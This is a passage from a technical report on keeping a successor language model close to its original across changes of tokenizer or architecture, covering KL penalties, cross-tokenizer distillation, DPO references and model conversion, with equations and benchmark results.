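The SimCT student was by far the closest to the teacher when judged by the teacher's predictions. However, Wang and colleagues describe it as the most collapsed of the students, and repetitive text is easy for any model to predict. On the teacher's text, it did worse than the student had before training. The misleadingly good score came from step 49, before the collapse was complete, and the repetition became extreme only after step 74.

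The middle column is a cross-entropy, which differs from the KL divergence by the entropy of the student's own text:

cross-entropy = KL(student ‖ teacher) + entropy of the student

A student can lower the cross-entropy by becoming more predictable, without coming closer to the teacher. Suppose the teacher answers yes 60 percent of the time and no 40 percent. A student that answers in the same proportions has a cross-entropy of 0.97 bits and a KL divergence of zero. A student that always answers yes has a lower cross-entropy, 0.74 bits, but its KL divergence is also 0.74 bits.

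To estimate the reverse KL, the program must subtract the student's bits per byte from the old model's on the same text. An ordinary KL penalty already does this, because its log-ratio contains both models' log-probabilities. The step is easy to miss in an audit, though, where it may seem enough to measure how probable the successor's responses are under the old model.

The last column is also a cross-entropy, but the term added to the KL is the entropy of the teacher's text, which is the same for every student, so differences in this column are differences in forward KL. By this measure, SimCT moved the student 0.006 bits per byte further from the teacher and BPM brought it 0.005 bits per byte closer, though differences this small could be noise.

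For the other two teachers, the highest-scoring BPM students predicted the teacher's text worse than the student did before training. Their loss on that text rose from 0.251 to 0.263 bits per byte with Qwen3-32B and from 0.282 to 0.295 with MiniMax-M2.7, while their average benchmark score rose by 14 points in both cases. Training used only text the student had written, so it didn't directly reward predicting the teacher's text. Still, these students learned many of their teachers' skills while becoming less like them by the one measure that a collapsed student couldn't do well on.

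## Using a model with another tokenizer as the reference in training

Reinforcement learning can keep a successor close to the original without translating probabilities or aligning tokens, as long as the penalty for diverging applies to the whole response. The successor generates a response, each model scores the finished text with its own tokenizer, and the program subtracts β times the difference in log-probability from the reward. But even a very long response yields only a single penalty, which makes training noisy. Splitting that penalty among the words reduces the noise but introduces bias.

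### A penalty on the finished response

Write y for the tokens the successor writes and s for the text they spell. The penalized reward is

A(y) = r(x, s) − β · [log π(y | x) − log π₀(s | x)]

Training needs the gradient of its average, which is the direction in which to change the successor's weights. A change in the weights affects both how often each response appears and the log-probability inside A:

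∇E[A(y)] = Σ A(y) · ∇π(y | x) + Σ π(y | x) · ∇A(y)

In the first sum, ∇π(y | x) equals π(y | x) · ∇log π(y | x), so the sum is an average over responses that the successor writes. In the second, only the term −β · log π(y | x) depends on the weights, and it contributes −β · Σ ∇π(y | x). Probabilities always add up to one, so this contribution is zero. What remains is the policy gradient:

∇E[A(y)] = E[A(y) · ∇log π(y | x)]

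Training uses the old model only to compute log π₀(s | x). The program runs the old model once over each finished response and never needs the model's vocabulary or token boundaries.

The log-ratio has to enter the reward as a fixed number. If the program instead adds it to the loss and differentiates it, the original model's log-probability drops out because it doesn't depend on the new model's weights. The remaining gradient term averages zero, so the log-ratio would add only noise.

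In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tested this mistake and three other arrangements. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems, using each model's starting version as the reference, so the two shared a tokenizer. Subtracting the plain log-ratio from the reward gave stable training and was the only arrangement with a gradient that is right on average. Differentiating the log-ratio made training unstable at several penalty strengths. With Schulman's variant, training collapsed when the variant was part of the reward, and was stable but had a biased gradient when it was part of the loss. The unbiased arrangement also produced better models, both in mathematics and on science questions outside the training data.

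These experiments test anchoring rather than distillation, so they are good evidence for the simple penalty, but only for responses of up to 1,024 tokens. GRPO, a popular training algorithm, computes Schulman's variant for each token and includes it in the loss. A developer using GRPO would have to change this before switching to a reference with another tokenizer.

The formula has a side effect because it uses the probability of the sampled tokens rather than that of the text. All the token sequences that spell a text have the same π₀(s | x), so the optimum makes them equally likely, and texts with many tokenizations gain probability. In the two-letter example, with Q as the reference and no reward, the optimal successor would write "ab" 46 percent of the time instead of 30 if it could write "ab" as one token or two. A trained model starts far from this optimum, so the effect is probably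 slow to appear. Blocking noncanonical tokens while the successor writes, and using the resulting distribution as π, prevents the effect.

### One response, scored twice

Suppose the successor answers a question with "It costs $120". Its tokenizer encodes the number as one token, while the reference's tokenizer splits it into three. The log-probabilities below are invented and given in nats.

| Text | Successor | Reference | Log-ratio |
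|---|---|---|---|
| It | −0.4 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| costs | −0.3 | −0.4 | 0.1 |
| $ | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.0 |
| 120 | −0.5 | −0.9 − 0.3 − 1.1 = −2.3 | 1.8 |
| end of response | −0.1 | −0.3 | 0.2 |
| Total | −1.4 | −3.7 | 2.3 |

The sequence-level penalty uses only the totals. With a reward of 1 and β = 0.1, the penalized reward is 1 − 0.1 · 2.3 = 0.77. Training programs usually subtract a baseline, such as the average penalized reward of other responses to the same prompt, which reduces noise in the gradient without changing its average. If the baseline is 0.5, the result is 0.27, and the update raises the log-probability of each of the successor's five tokens with that same weight.

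With β = 0.5, the penalized reward would be −0.15. If the baseline stayed at 0.5, the update would push down the probabilities of all five tokens, including "It" and "costs", although 78 percent of the departure comes from the amount.

### What one number per response costs

Over many responses, the undeserved credit and blame average out, because "It" also appears in responses that stay close to the reference, while "120" keeps appearing in those that don't. But averaging them out takes more responses when the responses are longer.

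Fu, Huang and colleagues (2026) derived worst-case limits on the variance of the update in *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation*. For a response of T tokens, the total log-ratio can be as large as T times the largest value for one token, and it multiplies a sum of T gradients, so the update can grow like T² and its variance like T⁴. If each token's gradient is multiplied only by that token's own log-ratio, the variance grows at most like T². Doubling the length can multiply the variance by 16 with the total log-ratio and by 4 with per-token log-ratios. Growth should normally be slower, because many of the terms cancel. If the terms were independent and averaged zero, the factors would be about 4 and 2.

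A total also doesn't show where the two models differ. In *A Token-Level Analysis of Sampled-Token Reverse-KL On-Policy Distillation*, Shao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distilled Qwen3-8B into a smaller Qwen3 model and ranked the tokens by the gap between the two models' log-probabilities. The top 10 percent accounted for 74.6 percent of the summed size of the gradients. If departures from an original are similarly concentrated, a few words in a long response will cause most of the penalty.

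*Trust Region Policy Distillation* (2026) notes that summing log-ratios creates a length bias. At 0.01 nats per token, they add up to 1 nat over 100 tokens and 100 nats over 10,000, so the penalty favours short answers unless the reward for a long one makes up the difference.

Many programs divide by the number of tokens to avoid this. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) points out that when lengths vary, the result is no longer a constant multiple of the sequence-level divergence. Across tokenizers, the penalty also depends on how finely the successor's tokenizer splits the text. A successor that needs 1.35 times as many tokens for the same text would receive a 26 percent smaller penalty for the same total departure. Dividing by bytes at least removes the dependence on the tokenizer.

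### Crediting individual spans

The easiest way to reduce the noise is to multiply each token's gradient by the sum of the log-ratios from that token on, leaving out the earlier ones. The successor samples "120" after it has written "It costs $", so the log-ratios of those earlier tokens can't depend on "120", and their product with its gradient averages to zero. In the example, the multiplier is the full 2.3 for "It", 2.0 for "120" and 0.2 for the end of the response.

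This introduces no bias when the models share a tokenizer. If their tokenizers differ, the program must use the aligned spans to work out which part of the old model's total belongs to which words. The method is then not quite exact, because later characters occasionally change how the old tokenizer splits earlier ones.

The token-level update removes much more of the noise by giving each token only its own log-ratio (0.2 for "It", 1.8 for "120" and 0.2 for the end). *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) explains that this update is unbiased for the divergence at a fixed position but usually biased for the whole sequence, because it leaves out the log-ratios of later tokens.

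Suppose the reference begins half its responses with A and half with B. The successor matches the reference after A, but a reward has moved it 0.5 nats away after B. The sequence-level penalty counts that later divergence against B, and alone it would raise the share of responses that begin with A to 1 / (1 + e^(−0.5)), or 62 percent. The token-level penalty would leave that share at 50 percent. For example, an anchored model might open with "Sure", which the original often wrote, and continue with instructions that the original would have refused to give. The token-level penalty applies to the instructions but does not discourage the opening that leads to them.

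Fu and colleagues also tried intermediate versions, which multiply each later log-ratio by a factor γ once for every step between it and the token. The token-level update has γ = 0 and the full version has γ = 1. In a small artificial task, a larger γ generally increased the variance, and at γ = 1 the model drifted instead of moving steadily towards its target. They concluded that training on long responses should stay at the token level. That is reasonable for distillation, but when there is a separate reward, the later log-ratios it omits could matter more, because the reward may be higher for openings after which the successor departs from the original.

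When the tokenizers differ, leaving out later terms also removes a useful cancellation. In the "Pay $12 now" example, both models give "12 now" a total probability of 0.2, so the sequence-level log-ratio is correctly zero. That zero is the sum of −1.39 for "12", which has probability 0.2 under the successor and 0.8 under the reference, and +1.39 for " now", which has probability 1 under the successor and 0.25 under the reference.

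An update that uses only each span's own term therefore makes the successor more likely to write "12". The penalty on " now" can't offset this, because " now" is the only possible continuation after "12". With no other reward, training would move a faithful model away from its reference until it wrote $12 in 50 percent of responses instead of 20. Adding the later terms to the credit for "12" brings that credit back to zero.

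### Leaving tokens out or sharing the difference

Two distillation methods from 2026 apply token-level updates across tokenizers. One of them, *SimpleOPD* (He, Lei and colleagues, 2026), uses the teacher's scores only where a student token and a teacher token cover exactly the same text. For all other student tokens, it uses the student's own log-probability in place of the teacher's, so the difference is zero and the token gets no signal.

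Their teacher was SU-01, a mathematics model that can reason for more than 100,000 tokens. They trained the students on 4,528 proof problems, with responses limited to 32,000 tokens, or 6,000 for GLM and Gemma. At first the students copied the length of the teacher's responses as well as its methods. Many of their responses grew until they hit the limit, because the teacher kept discouraging the markers that end the reasoning and the answer.

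He and colleagues removed the teacher's signal from those markers and added an ordinary KL penalty that kept the student close to its own starting version, which has the same tokenizer. For Intern-S2-Preview, the score on ProofBench, a test of written proofs, rose from 21.7 to 38.1 percent with the first change alone, to 38.5 with the second alone and to 44.5 with both. The KL penalty also reduced the share of truncated responses to nearly zero. Some results with both changes follow, for students whose tokenizer differs from the teacher's. AnswerBench tests final answers.

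| Student | ProofBench before | ProofBench after | AnswerBench before | AnswerBench after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intern-S2-Preview | 21.7 | 44.5 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 26.8 | 42.4 | 73.2 | 80.2 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 30.8 | 39.7 | 69.6 | 72.0 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 25.5 | 34.2 | 68.8 | 67.5 |

He et al. suggest that Gemma gained less because its tokenizer differs most from the teacher's. The models differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the tokenizer's effect. The strength of the KL penalty made only a modest difference. GLM scored 37.2, 39.7 and 38.0 percent on ProofBench with coefficients of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.2.

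In this design, the model with the other tokenizer supplies new skills, and the anchor is an ordinary reference model. To keep a successor close to its original, a developer would instead compute the penalty from the original's scores and train on a separate reward. Those scores don't constrain unmatched tokens, so a second KL penalty towards the successor's starting version would cover them.

Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Tokenizer Barrier*, kept the unmatched tokens. Their program divides the text into the shortest possible aligned spans and adds up each model's log-probabilities within each one. It then divides the difference among the student's tokens in proportion to how unlikely the student found them:

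credit for token i = (L_T − L_S) · log pᵢ / L_S

L_T and L_S are the teacher's and the student's total log-probabilities for the span, and pᵢ is the student's probability for the token. In one example, the teacher, Qwen3-8B, splits "120" into three tokens with log-probabilities of −1.81, −1.26 and −4.04, which total about −7.12. The student, a version of Llama 3.1 8B, writes it as one token with a log-probability of −9.21, so that token gets a credit of +2.09. In the same response, the student writes three dots and a closing bracket as two tokens, which get credits of −0.63 and −0.70. The teacher has a single token for them, with a log-probability of −15.91.

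The credits within a span always add up to the full log-ratio, so no part of the text is ignored. But each token gets credit only for its own span, and Niu and colleagues assume that two models with equal distributions assign a span equal probabilities. Their method would therefore make the "$12" error.

In the paper's tests, the Llama student's average over six benchmarks improved from 35.1 to 40.7 percent, while ALM reached 35.7. A second student, which learned from DeepSeek-R1, improved from 48.8 to 52.0. ALM used fixed training texts in this comparison, so part of the advantage may come from training the student on text it wrote itself.

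The Llama student gained 5.6 points, about the same as the 5.5 points a Qwen3 student gained from a teacher that shared its tokenizer. Niu and colleagues conclude that a tokenizer mismatch doesn't weaken distillation. The evidence is weak, because the two students started from very different scores, 35.1 and 52.6. The Llama student also began at 1.5 percent on GPQA-Diamond, a science test with four options per question, where guessing would give about 25 percent. It was probably failing to give answers in the expected format, and some of its improvement may have come from learning that format.

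### A different tokenizer in the reference slot of DPO

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses without a separate reward model. It starts from the reweighted reference π⋆, the optimum of the anchored objective, whose normalizing sum is Z(x), and solves for the reward:

r(x, y) = β · log [π⋆(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + β · log Z(x)

Suppose people preferred the response y⁺ to y⁻. A standard model of preferences gives this choice the probability σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). The term with Z(x) is the same for both responses and cancels. Putting the model in training in the place of π⋆ gives the loss:

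L = −log σ(β · [log π(y⁺ | x)/π₀(y⁺ | x) − log π(y⁻ | x)/π₀(y⁻ | x)])

Plain DPO works with any pair of tokenizers because the reference only has to score two finished texts. The program can compute these scores once, before training.

*CTPD* (Cross-Tokenizer Preference Distillation; Nguyen, Phi and colleagues, 2026) uses a teacher with a different tokenizer as the reference. It divides each response into aligned spans so that it can weight them differently, on the theory that large swings in reward within a response are a sign of unreliable preference labels.

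To set the weights, Nguyen and colleagues train two more copies of the teacher, T⁺ on the preferences and T⁻ on the same preferences reversed. The weight of a span p is

w = exp(μ · clamp(log [T⁺(p) / T⁻(p)], −0.5, 1.5))

where the clamp replaces values outside the range with the nearest limit, and μ is 1 for preferred responses and −1 for rejected ones. Weights thus run from 0.61 to 4.48 in preferred responses and from 0.22 to 1.65 in rejected ones. Each response gets the score

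R(x, y) = Σ w · log [π(p) / π₀(p)], summed over its spans

with both probabilities conditional on the preceding text, and the loss is −log σ(β · [R(x, y⁺) − R(x, y⁻)]), with β = 0.1.

In the main experiment, Qwen2.5-14B was the teacher and Llama-3.1-8B the student. Both first learned to follow instructions, and the student then trained on about 63,000 preference pairs. The scores are averages over six benchmarks.

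| Llama-3.1-8B after | Average score |
|---|---|
| Instruction training only | 64.54 |
| DPO | 65.64 |
| TIS-DPO (weighted tokens, no teacher) | 66.16 |
| CTPD with the student as reference | 65.27 |
| CTPD with the teacher as reference | 67.42 |

With the student as the reference, CTPD scored lower than plain DPO, so the spans and weights don't explain the improvement by themselves. Using the teacher as the reference instead added 2.15 points. In a smaller test, with a 7-billion-parameter teacher and a 1-billion-parameter student, CTPD scored 0.66 points higher than TIS-DPO. The results appear to come from one training run per method, so neither margin is certain.

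The reference affects DPO by deciding how much each pair counts. The gradient for a pair is proportional to

λ = σ(β · log [π₀(y⁺ | x)/π₀(y⁻ | x)] − β · log [π(y⁺ | x)/π(y⁻ | x)])

Suppose the model in training favours the preferred response by 5 nats. Then λ is 0.82 if the reference favours the same response by 20 nats, and 0.08 if the reference favours the rejected response by 20 nats. Using the original model as the reference would therefore weaken the effect of new preference labels that conflict with its preferences. But λ is always positive, so even for these pairs the loss never moves the successor back towards the original's preference, and it does not directly constrain responses that appear in no pair.

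CTPD is the closest published test of a reference with another tokenizer in preference training, but it gives little evidence of how well such a reference would keep a new model close to its original. The reference was a stronger contemporary model, not an older original, so the gain is best explained by the student learning from a more capable teacher. Using the teacher as the reference helped most on the mathematics problems of GSM8K, where the score rose from 52.7 to 57.5 percent. The other benchmarks also mostly test knowledge and reasoning. TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, comes closest to measuring a disposition, and the choice of reference changed that score by only half a point. Nguyen and colleagues do not report how close the student stayed to its reference.

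CTPD also computes a span's probability as the product of its tokens' probabilities, without correcting for tokenization bias. In plain DPO, the errors in neighbouring spans cancel in the total, but unequal weights prevent this. In the "$12" example, weights of 4.48 on the amount and 0.61 on " now" would give the faithful successor a score of −5.4 nats instead of zero. A developer who wants the reference model to serve as an anchor rather than a teacher would do better with plain DPO, which needs no spans.

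### Two references at once

A successor can have more than one reference. A developer might add the immediate predecessor to the original, because the predecessor knows more of what the successor is supposed to know. With a weight α for the original π₀ and 1 − α for the predecessor π₁, the objective is to maximize

E[r(x, y)] − β · [α · KL(π ‖ π₀) + (1 − α) · KL(π ‖ π₁)]

*Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) gives the exact solution. Because the weights add up to one, the two log-ratios combine into one:

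α · log(π/π₀) + (1 − α) · log(π/π₁) = log π − log(π₀^α · π₁^(1−α))

The objective is therefore the ordinary one with a weighted geometric mean as the reference, apart from a constant for each prompt. The optimum is

π⋆(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x)^α · π₁(y | x)^(1−α) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

If y is a finished text, the formula holds for any combination of tokenizers. The program scores the response with all three models and subtracts β times the combined log-ratio from the reward. It doesn't need to compute the geometric mean's normalizing constant, because that constant is the same for every response to a prompt.

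With a geometric mean, a response that either reference makes very unlikely will usually stay unlikely. Suppose the predecessor has drifted and now gives a harmful response half the time, while the original gives it once in a million times. With equal weights and no reward, the optimal model gives it 0.1 percent of the time. An ordinary average of the two models, which is the combined reference when the penalty uses forward KL, would give it 25 percent of the time. If either reference gives a response zero probability, the geometric mean does too.

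The references have to be combined over whole responses. *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (2026) derives the next-token probabilities of a geometric mean and shows that each token's score must also include a factor for everything that could follow. Suppose both references begin with A or B equally often and agree completely after A. After B, one continues with c 90 percent of the time and d 10 percent of the time, and the other does the opposite. Combining them token by token would keep A at 50 percent, but the true geometric mean begins with A 62.5 percent of the time because it gives less probability to openings after which the references disagree. The sequence-level penalty accounts for this automatically, though with its usual noise.

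The 2025 analysis is purely theoretical, and its guarantees assume that rewards are bounded. He and colleagues ran the nearest experiment, in which students stayed close to both a teacher and their own starting version. In an idealized case, where every token is aligned and totals are taken over whole responses, their KL coefficient of 0.5 would give the teacher a weight of two thirds and the starting version one third. Keeping the students close to their starting version was enough to stop the runaway growth in response length that the teacher had caused.

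The same veto makes it harder to teach the successor anything the original didn't know. If the original never learned a language, it gives good answers in that language very low probabilities, which lowers their probabilities in the combined reference too. *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* lets the weights vary with the prompt, so a developer could give the original less weight on prompts it can't handle. The successor could then depart furthest from the original on those prompts, where mainly the predecessor would constrain it.

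## Starting the successor close to the original

With an ordinary KL penalty, training starts from an exact copy of the reference, so the divergence is zero at the first step and the penalty only has to limit how far the model moves. A successor pretrained from scratch starts with its own knowledge and phrasing, so the penalty must first pull the model towards the original and then keep it there.

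### A budget spent before training begins

Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and β is 0.05. A copy of the original starts with an average reward of 0.3 and reaches 0.9 at a divergence of 10 nats per response. The penalty is then 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, so the objective rises from 0.3 to 0.4.

A freshly pretrained successor might start 200 nats from the original, with an initial penalty of 10, ten times the full range of the reward. Removing 20 nats of divergence is worth as much as raising the reward from 0 to 1, so training would consist almost entirely of imitating the original until most of the gap had closed. Lowering β to 0.0025 reduces the initial penalty to 0.5, but another 10 nats of divergence then adds only 0.025 to the penalty, too little to discourage the successor from moving further away.

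A fixed limit has the same problem. With a limit of 10 nats on each prompt, the successor exceeds the limit before its first update. Raising the limit to 210 nats permits far more change than the old limit did, even though it seems to leave the same room for movement. Suppose the original gives a harmful response to some prompt once in a million times. A successor that always gave this response would have a divergence of 13.8 nats on that prompt, which is over the old limit but well within the new one. The successor could lose harmless differences in wording and gain harmful differences while its total divergence fell.

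These numbers are invented, but Kishino and colleagues also found, in rough measurements, that models of the same type were more than twice as far apart as a model and its fine-tuned version. A penalty on whole responses is a poor way to close the gap, because each response yields only one noisy number.

Converting the original model avoids most of the problem. The developer changes the tokenizer or architecture of a copy, trains that copy to match the unmodified original, and continues from there.

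### Changing the tokenizer of a trained model

A model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for every token it can read, and usually another list for every token it can write. The new tokens in a changed vocabulary have neither, so the developer must choose starting values for them. In *TokAlign*, Li, Zhang and Zong (2025) keep the old values for tokens that appear in both vocabularies. For the others, they split a billion tokens' worth of text with each tokenizer, learn which tokens occur near each other, and copy the values of the old token with the most similar pattern of neighbors. They then train only the embeddings for the first half of the run and the whole model for the second half.

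An experiment with Pythia, an English-centred model, shows how far a model can drift from the original when only its vocabulary changes. Researchers gave the 1-billion-parameter version Qwen2's tokenizer and measured perplexity, adjusted to be comparable across the two vocabularies. FOCUS, an older method, builds each new embedding from the embeddings of tokens that both vocabularies share.

| Pythia-1B | English | Average of 13 languages |
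|---|---|---|
| Original | 21.7 | 8.2 |
| New vocabulary with FOCUS, before training | 1,800,000 | 310,000 |
| New vocabulary with TokAlign, before training | 100 | 120 |
| New vocabulary with TokAlign, after training | 23.6 | 6.9 |

Even with the better starting values, the converted model's loss on English text is about 1.5 nats per token higher than the original's, or about 300 nats over 200 tokens. This gap is measured on human-written text and is not a divergence between the two models, but it gives a rough idea of how much damage training must repair. Li and colleagues report that 5,000 training steps are enough to restore the original's general performance.

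The last row also shows that a model can score well without being a faithful copy. The model's average perplexity ended below the original's because it had improved in languages that Pythia handled badly, but its English got slightly worse, and both changes are departures from the original.

*Universal Cross-Tokenizer Distillation via Approximate Likelihood Matching* explicitly aims to keep the new model faithful to the original. It treats the change of tokenizer as self-distillation, in which the original is the teacher and the same model with a new tokenizer is the student. The experiments used only about 0.6 billion training tokens and the ALM loss, which compares the two models' probabilities for aligned spans. The scores are averages over seven tests of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following.

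| Model and new tokenizer | Original | Training on texts alone | ALM alone | ALM and texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B → Qwen2 | 58.0 | 51.6 | 55.1 | 54.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B → Qwen2 | 59.3 | 55.7 | 58.6 | 58.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B → bytes | 58.0 | 46.5 | 50.6 | 51.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B → bytes | 59.3 | 52.6 | 52.0 | 53.5 |

Training the new model to match the original preserved more than training it on good texts did, except when Llama moved to bytes with ALM alone. The best result was for Llama with Qwen2's tokenizer, which lost only 0.7 points on average. Some individual scores changed more. Llama's score fell from 40.2 to 33.3 on Chinese exam questions and rose from 43.9 to 45.6 on a set of science questions.

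Of the seven tests, instruction following is the closest to a disposition, and its scores were the least stable. With ALM alone, Llama's score barely changed under the new subword tokenizer (76.6 to 76.3) but fell to 49.2 with bytes. Gemma's fell from 62.5 to 53.2 even with subwords. When Singh and colleagues made the same change to Llama with ALM and texts, the score dropped by 7.8 points, compared with 2.5 here. Evidently, how much of this behaviour survives depends on training details that a developer can't take for granted.

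### Converting to bytes

*Bolmo* (Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) describes a larger conversion, in which the Allen Institute for AI turned Olmo 3 7B into a model that reads and writes bytes. The researchers kept the original Transformer, the main body of the network, and added small new networks around it. One of these reads the bytes and groups them into patches about the size of the old tokens. The Transformer processes one patch at a time, as it used to process tokens, and another small network turns its output into predictions of the next byte.

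The first stage used 9.8 billion tokens and trained only the new parts, keeping the Transformer frozen. The loss trained them to place boundaries where the old tokenizer would, to produce the same internal values as the original after four layers, and to give each patch the probability that the original gave the corresponding token. Training also included an ordinary loss for predicting the text.

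Comparing the two models' probabilities avoids tokenization bias because the new model also predicts where each patch ends. The old token "12" corresponds to the bytes "1" and "2" followed by a boundary, which is a different event from the same two bytes at the start of "120". The matching loss is therefore lowest only when the models agree.

In the second stage, the whole model trained on another 39.3 billion tokens, without the loss terms that had matched it to the original. Only its starting point and a loss on the boundaries still tied it to the original.

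| Tests | Olmo 3 7B | Bolmo 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling and characters | 56.0 | 75.1 |
| Programming | 39.5 | 40.7 |
| Mathematics | 55.3 | 48.9 |
| Science, multiple choice | 66.3 | 65.5 |
| Other subjects, multiple choice | 77.7 | 75.8 |
| Questions with open answers | 72.4 | 70.9 |

Minixhofer and colleagues attribute most of the remaining gap to the additional training rather than to the switch to bytes. The cause matters for judging byte models, but every departure counts when the aim is to anchor a new model to its original.

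The programming scores also obscure a change in behaviour. On the HumanEval test, Bolmo solved 40.6 percent of problems on the first attempt, and Olmo solved 49.0 percent. Given 16 attempts, Bolmo solved 74.7 percent and Olmo 71.1 percent. With the same sampling settings, the converted model apparently writes more varied programs, which are less often correct. A developer who wants a faithful copy could keep the matching terms through the second stage, though this would limit what the model can learn about bytes.

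Another experiment suggests that a converted model does not need to repeat the original's later training. The team subtracted the weights of the base Olmo 3 from those of a version trained with reinforcement learning to follow instructions, then added the difference to the matching layers of Bolmo. Bolmo's instruction-following score rose from 31.1 to 67.4 percent, about the same as the trained Olmo's 66.9. The method works only where the layers correspond one to one, and it sometimes fails even then. The instruction-following test also does not show whether subtler dispositions would transfer.

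### Replacing attention

A change of architecture usually leaves the vocabulary alone, so the developer can compare the original and the copy at every token. The most common conversion replaces attention, whose memory grows with the length of the text. At each token, an attention layer computes a query, a key and a value. It compares the current query with the keys of all earlier tokens and averages their values accordingly, so it must store every key and value. In its simplest form, linear attention adds each new pair to a table S of fixed size and reads from that:

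Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + kₜᵀ · vₜ, with output qₜ · Sₜ

The table can't hold a long text exactly, so most converted models are hybrids that keep full attention in some of their layers, often a quarter.

MOHAWK, which Bick and colleagues published in 2024, established the practice of matching a model from the inside out. It matched first the matrices with which each layer mixes information from different tokens, then the layers' outputs, and finally the next-token probabilities. Recent methods usually skip the matrices. Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models*, describe a typical sequence:

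1. The developer copies the query, key and value weights into new linear layers. Each new layer receives the original's internal values as input and learns to reproduce the output of the layer it will replace, by minimizing the squared difference.
2. A search decides which layers keep full attention.
3. The assembled hybrid learns to match the original's next-token probabilities on fixed texts, with the forward KL as the loss.
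4. The hybrid trains on longer texts to predict the next token, without reference to the original.

Layers that match well in isolation can still fail together, because each one passes its small errors to the next. The third stage addresses this by training all the layers at once. The fourth stage is a risk for an anchor for the same reason as Bolmo's second stage.

Good starting values greatly reduce the training a new model needs. *Taylor-Calibrate* (2026) found that copying the attention weights leaves the new layers' memory settings undetermined, so training uses many tokens to correct poor starting values. Its method sets these values from statistics of the original's attention and reaches the same quality with 4.9 to 9.2 times fewer tokens.

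The choice of layers in the second stage matters too. A model with 36 layers that keeps 9 of them has about 94 million possible arrangements. Chen, Thai and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right*, replace one layer at a time and keep those whose replacement most reduces recall of earlier text, relative to the effect on commonsense questions. This criterion would overlook a layer that mattered only for refusing requests. Lan and colleagues instead try whole arrangements during training and favour those that best match the original's probabilities. The search takes under four GPU-hours for models of up to 8 billion parameters. Matching the original's probabilities is the more suitable criterion for an anchor, particularly if the texts include the kinds of conversation that show the original's dispositions.

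### How much data, and what gets lost

Conversion can now be done with much less training data. According to Chen and colleagues, *The Mamba in the Llama* needed 20 billion tokens in 2024 and Jet-Nemotron needed 400 billion in 2025. Their own method, HALO, needed 2.3 billion to convert Qwen3 models, less than 0.01 percent of their pretraining data, and they reported performance comparable to the originals'.

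In *On-Policy Attention Linearization*, Raje, Nayak and colleagues (2026) tested several published conversions on harder tasks. The retrieval score is how often a model finds facts hidden in texts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, and the mathematics score is an average over tests ranging from school problems to contests.

| Original → converted model | Method | Retrieval | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
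| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct → QRWKV6-7B | RADLADS | 100.0 → 0.1 | 49.0 → 10.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct → Zebra-Llama-8B | Zebra-Llama | 99.8 → 67.9 | 36.0 → 21.6 |
| Qwen3-4B → HypeNet-5B | HALO | 99.9 → 58.0 | 58.5 → 6.4 |
| Qwen3-4B → OPAL-Qwen3 | OPAL | 99.9 → 100.0 | 81.1 → 67.6 |
| MiMo-7B-RL → OPAL-MiMo | OPAL | 97.0 → 97.7 | 77.3 → 72.2 |

Qwen3-4B has two mathematics scores because only the OPAL comparison let it reason at length before answering.

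OPAL, a method by Raje and colleagues, first trains the hybrid on fixed texts to match the original's layers and then its probabilities. It then adds on-policy distillation from the original, with the reverse KL averaged over positions as the loss. In a hybrid, an early mistake changes the running summary and so affects everything that follows. Training only on fixed texts doesn't teach the hybrid to recover from its own mistakes, because those texts never contain them.

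A controlled comparison supports this explanation. After 400 million tokens of training on its own responses, the Qwen hybrid solved 33.3 percent of the problems in the 2024 AIME contest. It solved 17.1 percent after the same amount of training on fixed texts, and 17.5 percent after training on responses written by the original model. The full procedure used 3 billion tokens, of which the hybrid wrote 2 billion. The resulting model needs about a quarter of the memory for long texts and generates text about twice as fast.

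The hybrids still lost some ability in the conversion. On commonsense questions, the two kept 87 and 94 percent of their originals' scores. The Qwen hybrid scored 65.9 on school problems with altered names and numbers, down from the original's 83.2, and 40.4 on the 2025 contest, down from 63.7. But the MiMo hybrid improved on its original, from 76.2 to 100 percent, when asked for several facts from a text of 32,000 tokens. The training prompts included synthetic retrieval tasks and mathematics, which probably helps explain why these abilities recovered so well. The training would do less to restore dispositions that none of its prompts call on.

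### Equal scores and equal behaviour

A benchmark score can stay the same while many answers change. Suppose the original answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, and the converted copy gets 8 of those wrong but 8 others right. Both score 70 percent, but 16 answers have flipped. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) introduced this count of flips for compressed models and found that the count correlates well with the KL divergence from the original. According to *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026), later work by Nikolić and colleagues found that KL tracks how much two models disagree, but not in which direction. A developer therefore needs to read the changed answers as well as count them.

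The training loss can also be misleading. *Stuck on "A"* (2026) describes the conversion of a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Matching the layers cut the loss from 9.48 to 4.13, but the score on a four-option exam stayed at 25 percent, the same as guessing. Further training raised it to 41.8 percent. The persona training came after the conversion, so it shows only that a converted model can learn a persona. It doesn't support the paper's claim that persona alignment can survive conversion with almost no extra effort.

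Searches turned up no conversion study that measured refusals or other safety behaviour before and after. There are indirect reasons to suspect that conversion could weaken such behaviour. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) links recognising harmful requests to attention, and writing refusals to the MLP layers, which process each position separately. Hybrid conversions replace most of the attention but keep the original MLP layers, so a converted model might still be able to write refusals but be worse at recognising harmful requests. In a related case, *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations* (2026) found that safety behaviour carried over to re-encoded text less reliably than task ability did.

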